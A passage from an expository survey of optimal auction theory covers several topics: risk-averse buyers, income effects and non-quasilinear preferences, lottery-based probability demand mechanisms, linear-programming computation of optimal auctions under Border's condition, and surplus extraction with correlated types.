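For some families of winning probabilities, the curve reduces the condition to one sum. If buyer i wins with probability u^(1/αᵢ − 1), where αᵢ is between 0 and 1, the promises are feasible exactly when the αᵢ add up to at most 1. For example, the seller could let one buyer win with probability u and two others with probability u³, because the αᵢ are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.

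### A ranking that depends on its own result

In Myerson's auction the object goes to the buyer with the highest marginal revenue, which depends only on that buyer's type and prior. For a buyer with weighting g, marginal revenue also depends on how often he wins:

θ − ((1 − F)/f)g′(x).

A risk-neutral buyer of type 0.6 with a uniform prior has a marginal revenue of 0.2. For a buyer with the same type and prior but g(x) = x², marginal revenue is 0.6 − 0.8x, where x is his winning probability. This is 0.44 if x = 0.2 and −0.12 if x = 0.9. The seller therefore needs the winning probabilities to rank the buyers, but those probabilities depend on the ranking. She has to find a *fixed point*, a set of winning probabilities that results from ranking buyers by the marginal revenues those same probabilities imply.

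The curve splits this into separate problems, one for each point. If the seller always sells, a buyer at his cutoff beats exactly those rivals who are below theirs, so his probability of winning is the product of the other buyers' cutoffs. Every marginal revenue then depends only on the cutoffs. At each point, the seller can fix the product of all the cutoffs and solve for the cutoffs that equalise marginal revenues. A buyer's cutoff stays at 1, the top of the curve, until his marginal revenue there is high enough to match the others'.

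Andreyanov and colleagues prove that the resulting auction is optimal if the environment is *regular* and the common marginal revenue never turns negative. Regularity has two conditions. First, a buyer's marginal revenue must rise if his rank rises by 1% and his winning probability falls by 1%. Second, along the curve from high types to low ones, the common marginal revenue must fall, and so must the cutoff of every buyer who has left the top. With linear utility, the first condition means that virtual values rise with the type, and it implies the second. With nonlinear revenue, the second condition is a separate restriction, which ensures that the seller doesn't have to pool types.

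The common marginal revenue may reach zero before the curve reaches the lowest types. If revenue is concave in the winning probabilities, as it is with risk-averse buyers, the seller then lowers each remaining type's winning probability until that type's marginal revenue is zero. Andreyanov and colleagues prove that this is optimal under regularity if marginal revenue also rises with the type. A risk-neutral buyer below this point gets nothing, because his marginal revenue is negative at any winning probability. A risk-averse buyer may still have a reduced chance of winning, as both buyers with types below 1/2 did in the two-buyer example.

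### Which buyers the seller favours

Andreyanov and colleagues apply the method to a group of buyers with the same prior. Some are risk-neutral, and others are risk-averse with the same strictly convex weighting g. The optimal auction favours the risk-averse buyers at low types and the risk-neutral buyers at high types.

Raising a risk-neutral buyer's probability of winning costs the seller (1 − F)/f per unit of probability in rent to higher types. For a risk-averse buyer who wins with probability x, the cost is g′(x) times as much. Since g is convex, g′(x) is below 1 when he rarely wins and above 1 when he wins often, and it equals 1 at a probability m. If buyers of the same type all won equally often, a buyer of rank u among n buyers would win with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so risk aversion would lower the cost below the rank where uⁿ⁻¹ = m and raise it above that rank. The result requires regularity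 and a positive marginal revenue at that rank.

A risk-averse buyer who is almost certain to win would pay a premium to remove the remaining risk of losing, so he is in effect a strong buyer. When his probability of winning is low, he is in effect a weak one. The seller handicaps the stronger buyer, as in Myerson's auction, but here a buyer's strength depends on his probability of winning.

For g(x) = x² we have m = 1/2, and with three buyers the switch comes at rank 1/√2, or about 0.707. Andreyanov and colleagues solve both mixed cases for uniform types, and their formulas give these winning probabilities:

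| Type | Two neutral, one averse: neutral | Two neutral, one averse: averse | One neutral, two averse: neutral | One neutral, two averse: averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 28% | 0% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 41% | 25% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 76% | 86% | 78% |

In both cases the seller never sells to a risk-neutral buyer whose type is below 1/2, as in Myerson's auction. With two risk-averse buyers, she always sells the object. With only one risk-averse buyer, the common marginal revenue reaches zero when his type is 1/3. Below 1/3, he wins with probability θ/(2(1 − θ)), the same as if he were the only buyer. Overall, the seller keeps the object about 4.7% of the time in this case.

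Each additional risk-averse buyer raises revenue, from 0.531 with none to 0.576, 0.617 and 0.650 with one, two and three.

Here, unlike in Myerson's auction, a third buyer affects which of two others ranks higher. A risk-averse buyer of type 0.6 outranks a risk-neutral rival of type up to 0.637 if the third buyer is risk-neutral, and up to 0.645 if the third buyer is risk-averse. The seller therefore needs every buyer's prior and weighting to compare any two buyers, and can't compute a score for each one separately.

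## When almost any preference is possible

In the problems so far, a single number could describe what the seller didn't know about each buyer. When almost any preference is possible, there is no such number, so she has no virtual value by which to rank buyers. Fewer mechanisms are also strategy-proof. Among strategy-proof mechanisms that always sell the object and treat buyers with the same preferences equally, a second-price auction earns the most at every profile of preferences, and therefore under any prior. With many buyers, a seller who may use lotteries and charge losers can earn more.

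### Buyers whose ranking depends on their wealth

An *income effect* is a change in the most a buyer would pay for the object when the buyer becomes richer or poorer. Borrowing costs create one. Suppose Carol values the object at 100, has 40 in cash and pays 25% interest on anything she borrows. She would pay up to 88, since she would have to borrow 48 and repay 60. With 60 in cash, she would pay up to 92. The income effect is positive when buyers would pay more if they were richer, and economists then call the object a *normal good*.

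Dave values the object at 90 and never needs to borrow. He would pay more than Carol would now, but less than she would if both had 20 more in cash. Neither is the higher type, so a set of preferences that includes both has no single order.

Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, study large sets of this kind. They exclude lotteries, so with one object a buyer either gets it or doesn't. Their richness condition is stronger than the one for single-crossing families, which requires that for any two bundles, one larger than the other, some type is indifferent between them. In a single-crossing family only one type is indifferent between two such bundles, so a single indifference determines the rest of the buyer's preferences.

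For almost any pair of indifferences, Kazumura and colleagues require the set to contain a preference that has both. For example, some buyer must be indifferent between getting the object for 10 and getting and paying nothing, and also between getting the object for 14.9 and paying 5 without getting it. The object is worth 10 to this buyer at first but only 9.9 after a loss of 5. The set must contain a preference for every such pair in which the object's worth falls by less than some fixed amount. That amount can be tiny, so a rich set can be as close as we like to the set of quasilinear preferences, which is not rich in this sense.

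### More preferences, fewer mechanisms

Each preference added to the set is another preference a buyer might have, and a buyer with that preference must not gain by lying. Some mechanisms that are strategy-proof for quasilinear buyers are therefore not strategy-proof on a rich set.

Suppose a seller can either charge 10 for the object, or charge 10 and also give every buyer 5, whether or not he buys. A quasilinear buyer makes the same choice either way. But a buyer with a positive income effect might pay at most 9.8 for the object without the 5 and at most 10.1 with it. He buys only if he gets the 5, so the two mechanisms don't sell to the same buyers.

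Kazumura and colleagues prove that on a rich set of preferences, each rule for who gets what can be paired with at most one payment rule. With quasilinear preferences, by contrast, the seller could add a constant to every payment.

The test for strategy-proofness has two parts. Everyone who gets the same outcome must pay the same price, and the mechanism must be *monotone*. Suppose one type gets outcome a, and another gets outcome b at payment p. The first type must then be willing to pay at least as much as the second to have a instead of (b, p). Monotonicity is necessary because the first type accepts a at its actual price and the second type turns it down.

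For quasilinear buyers, the test is too weak. A seller who charges 6 and sells to everyone with a value above 5 passes it, although a buyer with value 5.5 would lie to avoid buying. On a rich set, the same rule fails the test. Suppose one buyer is willing to pay 5.1 and finds buying at 6 as bad as losing 1.3, while another is willing to pay 4.9 and finds buying at 6 as bad as losing 1.15. Under this rule, the first buyer gets the object and the second doesn't, even though the first minds buying at 6 more. Kazumura and colleagues prove that on a rich set, the two parts of the test are also sufficient to ensure that no buyer gains by lying.

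### One buyer with income effects

A seller with one buyer can set the payment for getting nothing to zero without losing revenue. If she was paying possible buyers who didn't buy, she can stop and charge the lowest amount that any of those who did buy would pay. Everyone who bought before still buys, and the price doesn't fall. Kazumura and colleagues prove a version of this for any set of preferences and any finite number of outcomes.

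With one object, the seller has only the price κ left to choose. If G is the distribution function of the most the buyer would pay for the object starting from nothing, revenue is κ(1 − G(κ)), and the seller chooses κ as she would for a risk-neutral buyer whose value has the distribution G. She needs to know only G, however varied the buyer's possible preferences are.

This conclusion depends on excluding lotteries. For the utility θq − t² with types uniform between 0 and 1, the best fixed price earned 0.385 and the best menu with lotteries earned 0.408. Without lotteries, a seller with one object can offer only two bundles, the object or nothing, so the optimality of a fixed price follows almost immediately. The theorems add more when there are several different objects.

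### The best auction at every profile

Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2017), in *Strategy-proof multi-object mechanism design*, consider a seller with several objects and a larger number of buyers, each of whom can have at most one. They again exclude lotteries, and they impose five axioms:

- The mechanism is strategy-proof.
- No buyer ever does worse than by staying out.
- The seller always sells every object.
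- Two buyers with the same preferences get bundles that they like equally well.
- The seller never pays a buyer.

Among all mechanisms that satisfy these axioms, the *minimum Walrasian equilibrium price mechanism* raises the most revenue at every profile. It sets the lowest prices at which every buyer can have the option he likes best, counting "no object" as an option.

With one object, that price is the second-highest willingness to pay. At any lower price, at least two buyers would want the object. The mechanism is therefore a second-price auction in which each buyer bids the most he would pay for the object, starting with no object and no payment.

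This theorem needs a weaker richness condition than the first paper does. For one object, it is enough that between any two positive prices there is some possible willingness to pay. Quasilinear preferences and preferences with borrowing costs both meet this condition.

### Why the axioms force the price

Suppose three buyers would pay at most 8, 6 and 3 for one object. Losers pay nothing, because the seller can't pay them and they can't end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

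The winner must pay at least as much as any loser was willing to pay. Suppose the winner paid 5 and a loser was willing to pay 6. If the winner had the loser's preferences instead, he would still have to win at 5, because he could get the object at that price by misreporting his preferences and would like that better than losing. Two buyers would then have the same preferences, but one would get the object for less than he was willing to pay while the other got nothing, which violates equal treatment.

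So the buyer who would pay 8 must win, at a price of at least 6. Suppose the price were 7. By strategy-proofness, the price can't depend on the winner's own report, so if he were willing to pay only 6.5, he would still face a price of 7 and would refuse. The seller would then have to sell to another buyer for at least 6.5, but neither of the others would pay more than 6. So the price is exactly 6.

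With one object, the second-price auction is the only mechanism that satisfies the axioms, apart from differences in how ties are broken, so the seller has no other mechanism to choose. With several objects, Kazumura and colleagues construct other mechanisms that satisfy the axioms, some of which give a buyer a discount when the rivals have a particular combination of preferences. *Strategy-proof mechanism design with non-quasi-linear preferences* (Sakai and Serizawa, 2023) extends the revenue result to any number of objects.

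If the set includes all preferences with positive income effects, the second-price auction is still the best even when the seller may pay buyers, as long as her total loss has some limit. Whatever the limit is, some buyers have such strong income effects that satisfying equal treatment by compensating the loser would exceed it.

### What the axioms cost

Each axiom excludes auctions that sometimes earn more. Kazumura and colleagues give examples of such auctions. For comparison, the second-price auction earns 0.2 from two quasilinear buyers with values of 0.8 and 0.2.

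| Axiom dropped | Mechanism | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proofness | first-price auction, with bids of half the value | 0.4 |
| No loss from taking part | second-price auction plus a fee of 0.1 from each buyer | 0.4 |
| Always selling | second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal treatment | the first buyer may buy at 0.6, otherwise the second gets the object free | 0.6 |
| No payments to buyers | the first buyer receives 0.1 and may buy at 0.4, otherwise the second may buy at 0.4 | 0.3 |

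In the last row, the gift is half the second buyer's value, the first buyer's price is twice that value, and the second buyer's price is half the first buyer's value.

The fee raises revenue at every profile, but the loser would be better off staying out. None of the other mechanisms earns more at every profile. If the values are 0.4 and 0.3, the reserve of 0.5 earns nothing, while the second-price auction earns 0.3. Weighing such gains and losses requires a prior, but the axioms make one unnecessary by ruling out the mechanisms that would require the comparison.

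With two risk-neutral buyers with uniformly distributed values, the second-price auction earns 1/3 on average, a fifth less than the 5/12 from Myerson's auction. The entire loss comes from requiring the seller to sell. Kazumura and colleagues point out that if buyers share a regular prior and the seller must always sell, Myerson's formula gives the object to the buyer with the highest value, even if honesty only has to be optimal on average.

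Requiring strategy-proofness also reduces revenue when buyers are risk-averse. With two buyers who have square-root utility, a first-price auction without a reserve always sells, as the strategy-proof auction does, but it earns 4/9 instead of 1/3.

In an earlier draft, *Multi-object auction design* (2017), Kazumura and colleagues say the requirement to sell is perhaps their most controversial axiom. They defend it for governments because governments often can't commit to leaving public assets unsold. After India's 2016 spectrum auction left many blocks unsold, the government was expected to auction them again.

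### Selling chances of winning

*Auction design without quasilinear preferences* (Baisa, 2017) still assumes a prior, and allows lotteries and payments by losing bidders. Buyers may differ in wealth, attitude to risk and borrowing costs all at once, and their types may be correlated. The only assumptions about preferences are that buyers are risk-averse and that the object is a normal good.

In Baisa's main example, a buyer has 100 in the bank, and his utility is the square root of his final wealth, plus 4 if he owns the object. He would pay up to 64 for the object, because √36 + 4 = √100. He would pay up to 36 for an even chance of getting it, even if he had to pay whether or not he won, because √64 + 2 is also 10. That is equivalent to a rate of 72 for the whole object. The rate approaches 80 as the chance shrinks to zero.

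The buyer pays the highest rate for the first bit of probability because he is still rich when he buys it. Paying the first dollar lowers his utility by 1/20 of a unit, but after he has paid 64, paying another dollar lowers it by 1/12. A seller who sells the whole object to one buyer collects 64. If she instead sells equal chances to n such buyers, each pays less and stays richer, so she can collect 80 − 16/n in total, or 72 from two buyers and 78.4 from ten.

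In the earlier one-buyer problems, lotteries helped the seller separate types she couldn't observe. The lotteries here would help her even if she knew every buyer's preferences. They can also benefit the buyers. In a second-price auction, two such buyers both bid 64 and get a utility of 10. If each instead pays 32 for an even chance of getting the object, the seller still receives 64 and each buyer's expected utility rises to 10.25.

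Risk aversion alone doesn't produce this gain. In Maskin and Riley's main case, the object is equivalent to an amount of money θ, so a buyer would pay up to θ for it however rich he is. He would never pay more than θ per unit of probability, even with full insurance.

### The probability demand mechanism

A seller could run a raffle, but she would need to know the buyers' preferences well to price the tickets. Baisa's *probability demand mechanism* finds the prices from the buyers' reports:

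1. Each buyer reports a type and a demand curve, which gives the chance of winning he wants at each price per unit of probability.
2. The seller finds the lowest price at which the demands add up to one. Each buyer wins with the probability he demanded at that price.
3. For each buyer, the seller works out how much probability the rivals leave over at each price. The buyer pays for each bit of probability the price at which it first becomes available.
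4. The seller divides this expected payment between winning and losing in the way the buyer likes best.

The third step resembles a second-price auction because the rivals' demands determine a buyer's prices. In the example, the buyer demands a chance of (100 − p²/64)/p at price p, up to 1. He demands the object with certainty at prices below 54.2 and no chance of it above 80. In the fourth step, he pays the same amount whether he wins or loses.

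With two such buyers, demand equals supply at a price of 65.6, and each wins half the time. Neither pays 65.6 per unit throughout, because the rival starts leaving some probability over at 54.2. Each pays 29.8 in total, so the seller earns 59.6, less than the 64 from a second-price auction. With more buyers, the rivals leave nothing over until the price is higher:

| Buyers | First-price or second-price auction | Probability demand mechanism, honest reports | Raffle priced with full knowledge |
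|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 59.6 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 67.8 | 74.7 |
| 5 | 64 | 73.1 | 76.8 |
| 10 | 64 | 76.7 | 78.4 |

The mechanism isn't strategy-proof. If a buyer could buy any amount of probability at a constant price, he would do best to report his true demand. Here, he pays less for earlier units of probability than for the last one, which is like getting a refund. Since the object is a normal good, the refund makes him want a higher probability of winning it, so he may overstate his demand. Baisa proves that he never gains by understating it, and uses truthful reports to calculate a lower bound on revenue.

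### How many buyers it takes

If every buyer is willing to take part, a seller's expected revenue cannot exceed the highest expected payment per unit of probability that any possible buyer would make for a first small chance of winning. Baisa proves that the mechanism's revenue approaches this limit as the number of buyers grows. With enough buyers, many have preferences close to those of the keenest type. At a price slightly below the limit, these buyers together demand more probability than is available, so nobody can buy any for less.

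Auctions in which the highest bidder always wins stay below the limit by a fixed amount, however many buyers there are. This holds for first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, with or without reserves and entry fees, if buyers can leave for free and ties have probability zero. Such an auction often sells to buyers who were already likely to win, and nobody pays the top rate for a large chance of winning.

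The proof allows demand to be high or low for everyone at once, as long as there are finitely many such states and buyers' types are drawn independently within each state. It doesn't establish how many buyers are enough in general, or which auction is best when there are few.

Baisa simulates a case with borrowing costs, in which values are uniform between 5 and 15 and a loan of m carries an interest rate of m%. A buyer with value 15 would pay about 13.2 to get the object for certain, but up to 15 per unit of probability for a small chance of getting it. With four or more buyers, the mechanism earns more than the first-price and second-price auctions even if everyone reports honestly. With 21 or more, its average revenue exceeds what any buyer would pay to get the object for certain.

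## Computing the optimal auction from a known prior

For most priors and utility functions, the optimal auction has no formula. A seller who knows both can still compute it by solving a finite optimisation problem. If each buyer has finitely many types, she can make the problem linear, even when buyers are risk-averse, without assuming single-crossing or any other order on the types. Correlation between types makes the problem larger, and intractable for some kinds of auction, but it can also let her take the buyers' entire surplus.

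### A linear program for risk-neutral buyers

A *linear program* maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints that compare other weighted sums of those unknowns. Software can solve such programs with many thousands of unknowns. If no small change allowed by the constraints improves a solution, that solution is the best overall.

Suppose type θ of buyer i has probability fᵢ(θ). The unknowns are each type's interim winning probability Qᵢ(θ) and average payment Tᵢ(θ). The seller maximises the sum of fᵢ(θ)Tᵢ(θ) over all buyers and types, subject to these constraints:

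- θQᵢ(θ) − Tᵢ(θ) ≥ θQᵢ(s) − Tᵢ(s) for every buyer and every pair of types θ and s.
- θQᵢ(θ) − Tᵢ(θ) ≥ 0 for every buyer and type.
- For any group of types, the probability that the winner's type belongs to the group is at most the probability that some buyer's type does. This is Border's condition.

The earlier example, in which two buyers each have value 60 or 100 with equal probability, can be solved by hand. The seller charges low types their full value, 60Q(60), and high types 100Q(100) − 40Q(60), which leaves high types just willing to report their value truthfully. She then earns 10Q(60) + 50Q(100) from each buyer on average. Border's condition requires Q(100) ≤ 3/4 and Q(60) + Q(100) ≤ 1. Her revenue is highest at Q(100) = 3/4 and Q(60) = 1/4, where she earns an average of 80 from the two buyers together.

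If the true types are continuous, a finite list only approximates them and can overstate the seller's revenue. With one buyer and ten equally likely types 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, a price of 0.5 earns 0.30. The best price earns 0.255 with a hundred types and 0.25 under the uniform prior. The program ensures truthful reporting only for the listed types, so the seller should recompute revenue by letting the types in between choose their favourite bundles.

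### Fifty promises instead of 100,000 profiles

The seller could instead choose a winning probability and a payment for every buyer at every profile. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011) point out in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* that this program grows exponentially with the number of buyers. Five buyers with ten types each have 100,000 profiles and therefore a million unknowns. The same buyers have only 50 interim winning probabilities and 50 average payments, with 450 possible misreports to deter.

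Border's condition is now the difficult part, because 50 types form about 10¹⁵ groups. Cai and colleagues prove that 50 well-chosen groups are enough to test any given set of winning probabilities. For each type, the seller multiplies its winning probability by the chance that the same buyer has a type that wins no more often. She then lists all buyers' types from the highest product to the lowest and tests only the groups made up of the first type, the first two, the first three, and so on.

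For example, suppose Alice's type is high or low with equal probability. The seller promises her the object for certain if her type is high, and a 65% chance if it is low. Bob's type is high with probability 1/4, and the seller promises him a 60% chance if it is high and nothing otherwise. The seller can't keep these promises, because when Bob's type is high, he can win only if Alice's type is low, which happens half the time.

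If the seller lists types by winning probability, she misses the problem, because Alice's low type comes before Bob's high type and every group from the top of the list passes. The products are 1 for Alice's high type, 0.6 for Bob's high type and 0.325 for Alice's low type, so if she lists types by product instead, the second group contains the two high types. This group fails because the object would have to go to one of them with probability 0.65, while at least one of them is present with probability only 0.625.

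The one-curve test of Andreyanov and colleagues checks the same thing for continuous types, but unlike the test by Cai and colleagues, it requires types to be ordered and higher types to win at least as often as lower ones.

The seller can't write the 50 groups that matter into the program in advance, because they depend on the promises. She can solve the program with a few of Border's inequalities, test the solution, add an inequality it violates, and solve again. The version of this procedure with a guaranteed running time uses the ellipsoid method, which *Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction* (Alaei, Fu and colleagues, 2012) describes as impractical.

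Alaei and colleagues avoid it by adding unknowns. They imagine that the seller starts with a token and visits the buyers in a fixed order. Each buyer takes the token from its current holder with a probability that depends on their two types, and whoever holds it at the end wins. They prove that this game can produce every feasible set of interim winning probabilities.

The new unknowns are the probabilities that one type takes the token from another. Each is at most the probability that the second type holds the token times the probability of the first type, which is a linear constraint. With five buyers and ten types each, about 1,200 extra unknowns and as many constraints replace the 10¹⁵ inequalities.

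The solution also specifies how to run the auction. In the example with values of 60 and 100, the first buyer always takes the token from the seller. The second buyer always takes it from a lower type, never from a higher type, and half the time from an equal one. The token moves like a flow through a network, and *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) derives Border's theorem from a standard theorem about such flows.

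### Solving for one buyer at a time

Alaei and colleagues also split the seller's problem into single-buyer problems. For each buyer, they cap each type's winning probability and ask how much the seller could earn from that buyer alone. They then choose all the buyers' caps together to maximise total revenue subject to Border's condition, since buyers affect one another only through the caps.

The second step is tractable because revenue from a buyer is a concave function of the caps. Given two sets of caps, the seller can toss a coin to choose between the best mechanisms for each. A buyer who would be honest in both mechanisms is honest in the mixture, and the seller earns the average of the two revenues. The mixture satisfies the average caps, so the best mechanism under those caps earns at least as much.

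This argument requires buyers to maximise expected utility, since buyers who don't may not value a mixture at its average. If buyers instead weight winning probabilities by a convex function g, the revenue formula of Gershkov and colleagues is concave, so the second step still works.

Buyers' types can differ in several ways at once, including value, budget and risk aversion. Earlier sections assumed that the seller knows how risk-averse each buyer is, but here she needs only a prior over the possibilities. Combining ten values with ten degrees of risk aversion gives 100 types and 9,900 possible misreports per buyer, which is still manageable. But the seller must know the joint probability of each combination of value and risk aversion, which is a lot to know.

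### Risk-averse buyers and a list of payments

With risk-averse buyers, the payments appear inside a curved utility function, so the incentive constraints are no longer linear. Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna (2011), in *Mechanism Design and Risk Aversion*, get around this by fixing a list of possible payments p₁, p₂, … and letting the seller choose only their probabilities. Let hᵢ(θ, j) be the probability that type θ of buyer i wins and pays pⱼ, and kᵢ(θ, j) the probability that it loses and pays pⱼ. If type θ reports s, expected utility is the sum over j of

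hᵢ(s, j)Uᵢ(θ − pⱼ) + kᵢ(s, j)Uᵢ(−pⱼ).

The seller can work out Uᵢ(θ − pⱼ) and Uᵢ(−pⱼ) beforehand, so this is a weighted sum of unknowns. She maximises the sum of fᵢ(θ)pⱼ[hᵢ(θ, j) + kᵢ(θ, j)] over all buyers, types and payments, subject to these constraints:

- Every type gets at least as much expected utility from an honest report as from any other report.
- Every type gets at least Uᵢ(0), its utility from staying out.
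- For each type, the probabilities hᵢ(θ, j) and kᵢ(θ, j) are non-negative and add up to one over all j.
- The winning probabilities, which are the sums of hᵢ(θ, j) over j, satisfy Border's condition.

Bhalgat and colleagues omit the second constraint from their printed program. Without it, only the largest payment on the list would limit what the seller could charge.

With 100 possible payments and five buyers with ten types each, the program has 10,000 of these unknowns but still has 450 incentive constraints.

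Restricting payments to a coarse list need not reduce the seller's revenue much. In the earlier example, where buyers with values of 60 or 100 have utility −2^(−x/40), the best auction charges low types 38.44 if they win and 5.71 if they lose, and earns 83.70. If the list contains only whole numbers, the seller can replace 38.44 with a lottery between 38 and 39. These buyers dislike an even chance of paying 38 or 39 as much as paying 38.502 for sure, so the lottery costs her at most about 0.002. Her total revenue is within 0.005 of 83.70.

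Sometimes random payments themselves benefit the seller, as in Maskin and Riley's example, where a random price deters a very risk-averse high type. The program finds such auctions without being set up specifically for them.

Bhalgat and colleagues prove that, for any given list of payments, the seller can find the exact Bayesian optimum in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their result covers buyers with different priors and utilities, but the seller must know every utility function, and types must be independent.

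Under their second algorithm, honest reporting maximizes each buyer's expected utility over the auction's own lotteries, whatever the others report. The algorithm replaces Border's condition with the weaker requirement that the seller promises at most one object on average. She then approaches the buyers one by one, starting with those who bring in the most revenue per unit of winning probability, and stops when the object is sold. A buyer's report doesn't affect his place in the queue, so he has no new reason to lie.

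This auction earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the Bayesian optimum. It loses revenue because more than one buyer may qualify to win the single object. If two identical buyers each win half the time in the program, the seller reaches the second only half the time and collects three-quarters of the program's revenue. With many buyers who each have a small chance of winning, the share falls towards 63%.

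### Fixed types or fixed menus

The linear program fixes the types in advance and allows each type its own bundle. Goswami's finite-menu program instead keeps a continuum of types, limits the menu to l bundles, and treats the cut-off types between bundles as unknowns. A menu of ten bundles has only 29 unknowns, but the program is not linear because its constraints multiply unknowns together. Even when the buyer's payoff is θq − t, the indifference condition for each cut-off type contains the product of a cut-off and a probability. A search that improves the menu in small steps can therefore stop before it reaches the best menu.

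Hartline's irregular prior, for which the best price is 2, shows this even with a single price. A search that starts at a price of 5 moves down to 4 and stops there, because every nearby price earns less. The seller then earns a fifth less than she would at a price of 2. A linear program over a fine grid of types avoids this problem because any local optimum is also a global one.

Goswami suggests solving the program for increasingly large menus until revenue stops changing much. The seller could start each search from the solution to a linear program. Goswami's approach relies on single-crossing to determine which types choose which bundle, whereas the linear program has a constraint for every possible misreport.

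### Correlated types and full extraction

If types are correlated, two types who make the same report can have different chances of winning. A single number Qᵢ(s) is then no longer enough to value a report s, and the seller has to go back to working with type profiles.

Correlation can also raise the seller's revenue. In Myerson's example, she used a side bet on the rival's report to extract the full value of the object. This is a case of a general result by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean. According to *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014), their auction is strategy-proof, no type loses on average by taking part, and the seller captures the entire surplus, provided the distribution satisfies a certain condition.

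Suppose two risk-neutral buyers again have values of 60 or 100 with equal probability, but their values match with probability 3/4. In a second-price auction, a buyer with value 100 gains 40 when the rival's value is 60, for an expected gain of 10. A buyer with value 60 gains nothing. The seller adds an entry charge that depends only on the rival's report. A buyer pays 15 if the rival reports 100 and receives 5 if the rival reports 60.

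A low type expects to break even on this charge, since (3/4)(5) = (1/4)(15). A high type expects to pay (3/4)(15) − (1/4)(5) = 10, which equals his expected gain from the auction. A buyer cannot change his own charge by lying, so honesty is still best whatever the rival reports. The charge raises the seller's expected revenue from 75 to 85, the full expected value of the object to whoever values it most.

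In this example, the method requires only that the two types hold different beliefs about the rival. But the weaker the correlation, the larger the payments to and from the buyer. If the values match with probability 0.51, a buyer pays about 500 when the rival reports 100 and receives about 480 otherwise, for an object worth at most 100. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010) object in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* that such charges give buyers little reason to enter. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010) add in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* that the scheme is especially impractical when buyers can easily withdraw after the auction.

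### When no buyer may end up worse off

Both papers therefore require that no honest buyer loses by taking part, whatever the others report. In a deterministic strategy-proof auction, each buyer then faces a price that depends on the rivals' reports, and losers pay nothing. The seller must choose these prices so that at most one buyer accepts.

In the example, the seller can offer buyer 1 a price of 60 when buyer 2 reports 60. Buyer 1 accepts whether his value is 60 or 100, so the expected revenue from this offer is 60 × 1/2 = 30. She can also offer buyer 2 a price of 100 when buyer 1 reports 60, which adds 100 × 1/8 = 12.5. If both report 100, she sells to either at 100, which adds 37.5. At most one of these sales occurs, so her total expected revenue is 80. This is the most she can earn under the stronger participation requirement, even if she uses lotteries.

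With two buyers, the profiles form a table, and each price covers part of a row or part of a column. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos turn the problem of choosing parts that don't overlap into a graph problem that computers can solve quickly, because every possible overlap is between a row and a column. With three buyers, the prices cover parts of lines running in three directions through a cube. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos prove that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even getting within about 0.05% of the best revenue is NP-hard.

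The deterministic problem is hard because every winning probability must be zero or one. Allowing lotteries removes this difficulty. Dobzinski and colleagues write a linear program whose variables are each buyer's winning probability and average payment at every relevant profile. It finds the best randomised auction for any number of buyers, in time polynomial in the number of profiles that can occur.

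With two buyers, lotteries don't raise revenue, because every randomised auction is a mixture of deterministic ones. With more buyers they can, but Dobzinski and colleagues prove that the best deterministic auction always earns at least three-fifths as much as the best randomised one. The gap in their example is only 0.1%.

The list of profiles may itself be too long, since thirty buyers with two possible values each have over a billion profiles. Dobzinski and colleagues build on Amir Ronen's *lookahead auction*, which makes an offer only to the highest bidder, at the best price for the seller given what the others reported. It earns at least half the optimal revenue. When buyers are risk-neutral, it is also, apart from ties, the best auction under Goswami's lower-efficiency axiom. The axiom therefore costs the seller at most half of what she could earn under these participation rules.

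If the seller keeps the top two bidders instead of one and runs the best auction for them given the other bids, the guarantee rises to three-fifths. Keeping more bidders moves the guarantee toward two-thirds but also makes the programs larger.

### Correlation with risk-averse buyers

Side bets are less attractive when buyers dislike risk, because the seller must compensate them for bearing it. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a result by Robert that full extraction fails if buyers are risk-averse or have limited liability. But Eső (2005), in *An optimal auction with correlated values and risk aversion*, found that with two types and constant absolute risk aversion, the optimal auction still extracts all buyer surplus whenever the correlation exceeds 1/3 in absolute value, no matter how risk-averse the buyers are.

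A short calculation explains the threshold for positive correlation when high and low values are equally likely. Suppose the two bidders' values match with probability m, so their correlation is 2m − 1. The seller charges low types more when the rival reports a high value, to deter high types from posing as low types. Suppose she raises this charge slightly and discounts every payment by low types just enough to leave them as well off as before.

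The seller loses at most the discount on low types, and the same amount again on high types because the discount makes posing as a low type more attractive. But a high type meets a high rival m/(1 − m) times as often as a low type does. If high types still have some surplus, the higher charge therefore reduces their gain from posing as low types by at least m/(1 − m) times the discount. Whatever the degree of risk aversion, the change is profitable whenever m/(1 − m) is above 2, which means that m is above 2/3 and the correlation is above 1/3.

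With m = 3/4 and utility −2^(−x/40), the seller charges high types 100 if they win and nothing if they lose. Low types pay 58.04 if they win, receive 1.58 if they lose to another low type, and pay 5.01 if they lose to a high type. Both types are indifferent between participating and staying out. The seller earns 84.92 of the available 85, and the remaining 0.08 compensates low types for bearing risk.

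Eső notes that a sufficiently risk-averse seller would not extract all the surplus at any positive correlation, even from risk-neutral buyers. Page proved in *Optimal Auction Design with Risk Aversion and Correlated Information* that an optimal auction still exists when the seller and buyers are all risk-averse and their information is correlated and multidimensional.

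## Selling well with little knowledge of the prior

To solve the programs in the previous section, the seller must know the probability of every type and, if buyers are risk-averse, every utility function. Without this knowledge, she can still run an ordinary auction. If she faces several risk-neutral buyers, she usually loses little by not setting a reserve price. If the buyers are risk-averse, a first-price auction often does well without any prior. The large losses occur under priors that make very high values rare but not negligible.

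### What the missing reserve costs

With n buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, a second-price auction without a reserve earns (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 2⁻ⁿ/(n + 1) below the optimum. The loss is 1/12 for two buyers and about 0.005 for five. A reserve matters only when at most one buyer's value is above it, and this becomes unlikely as n grows.

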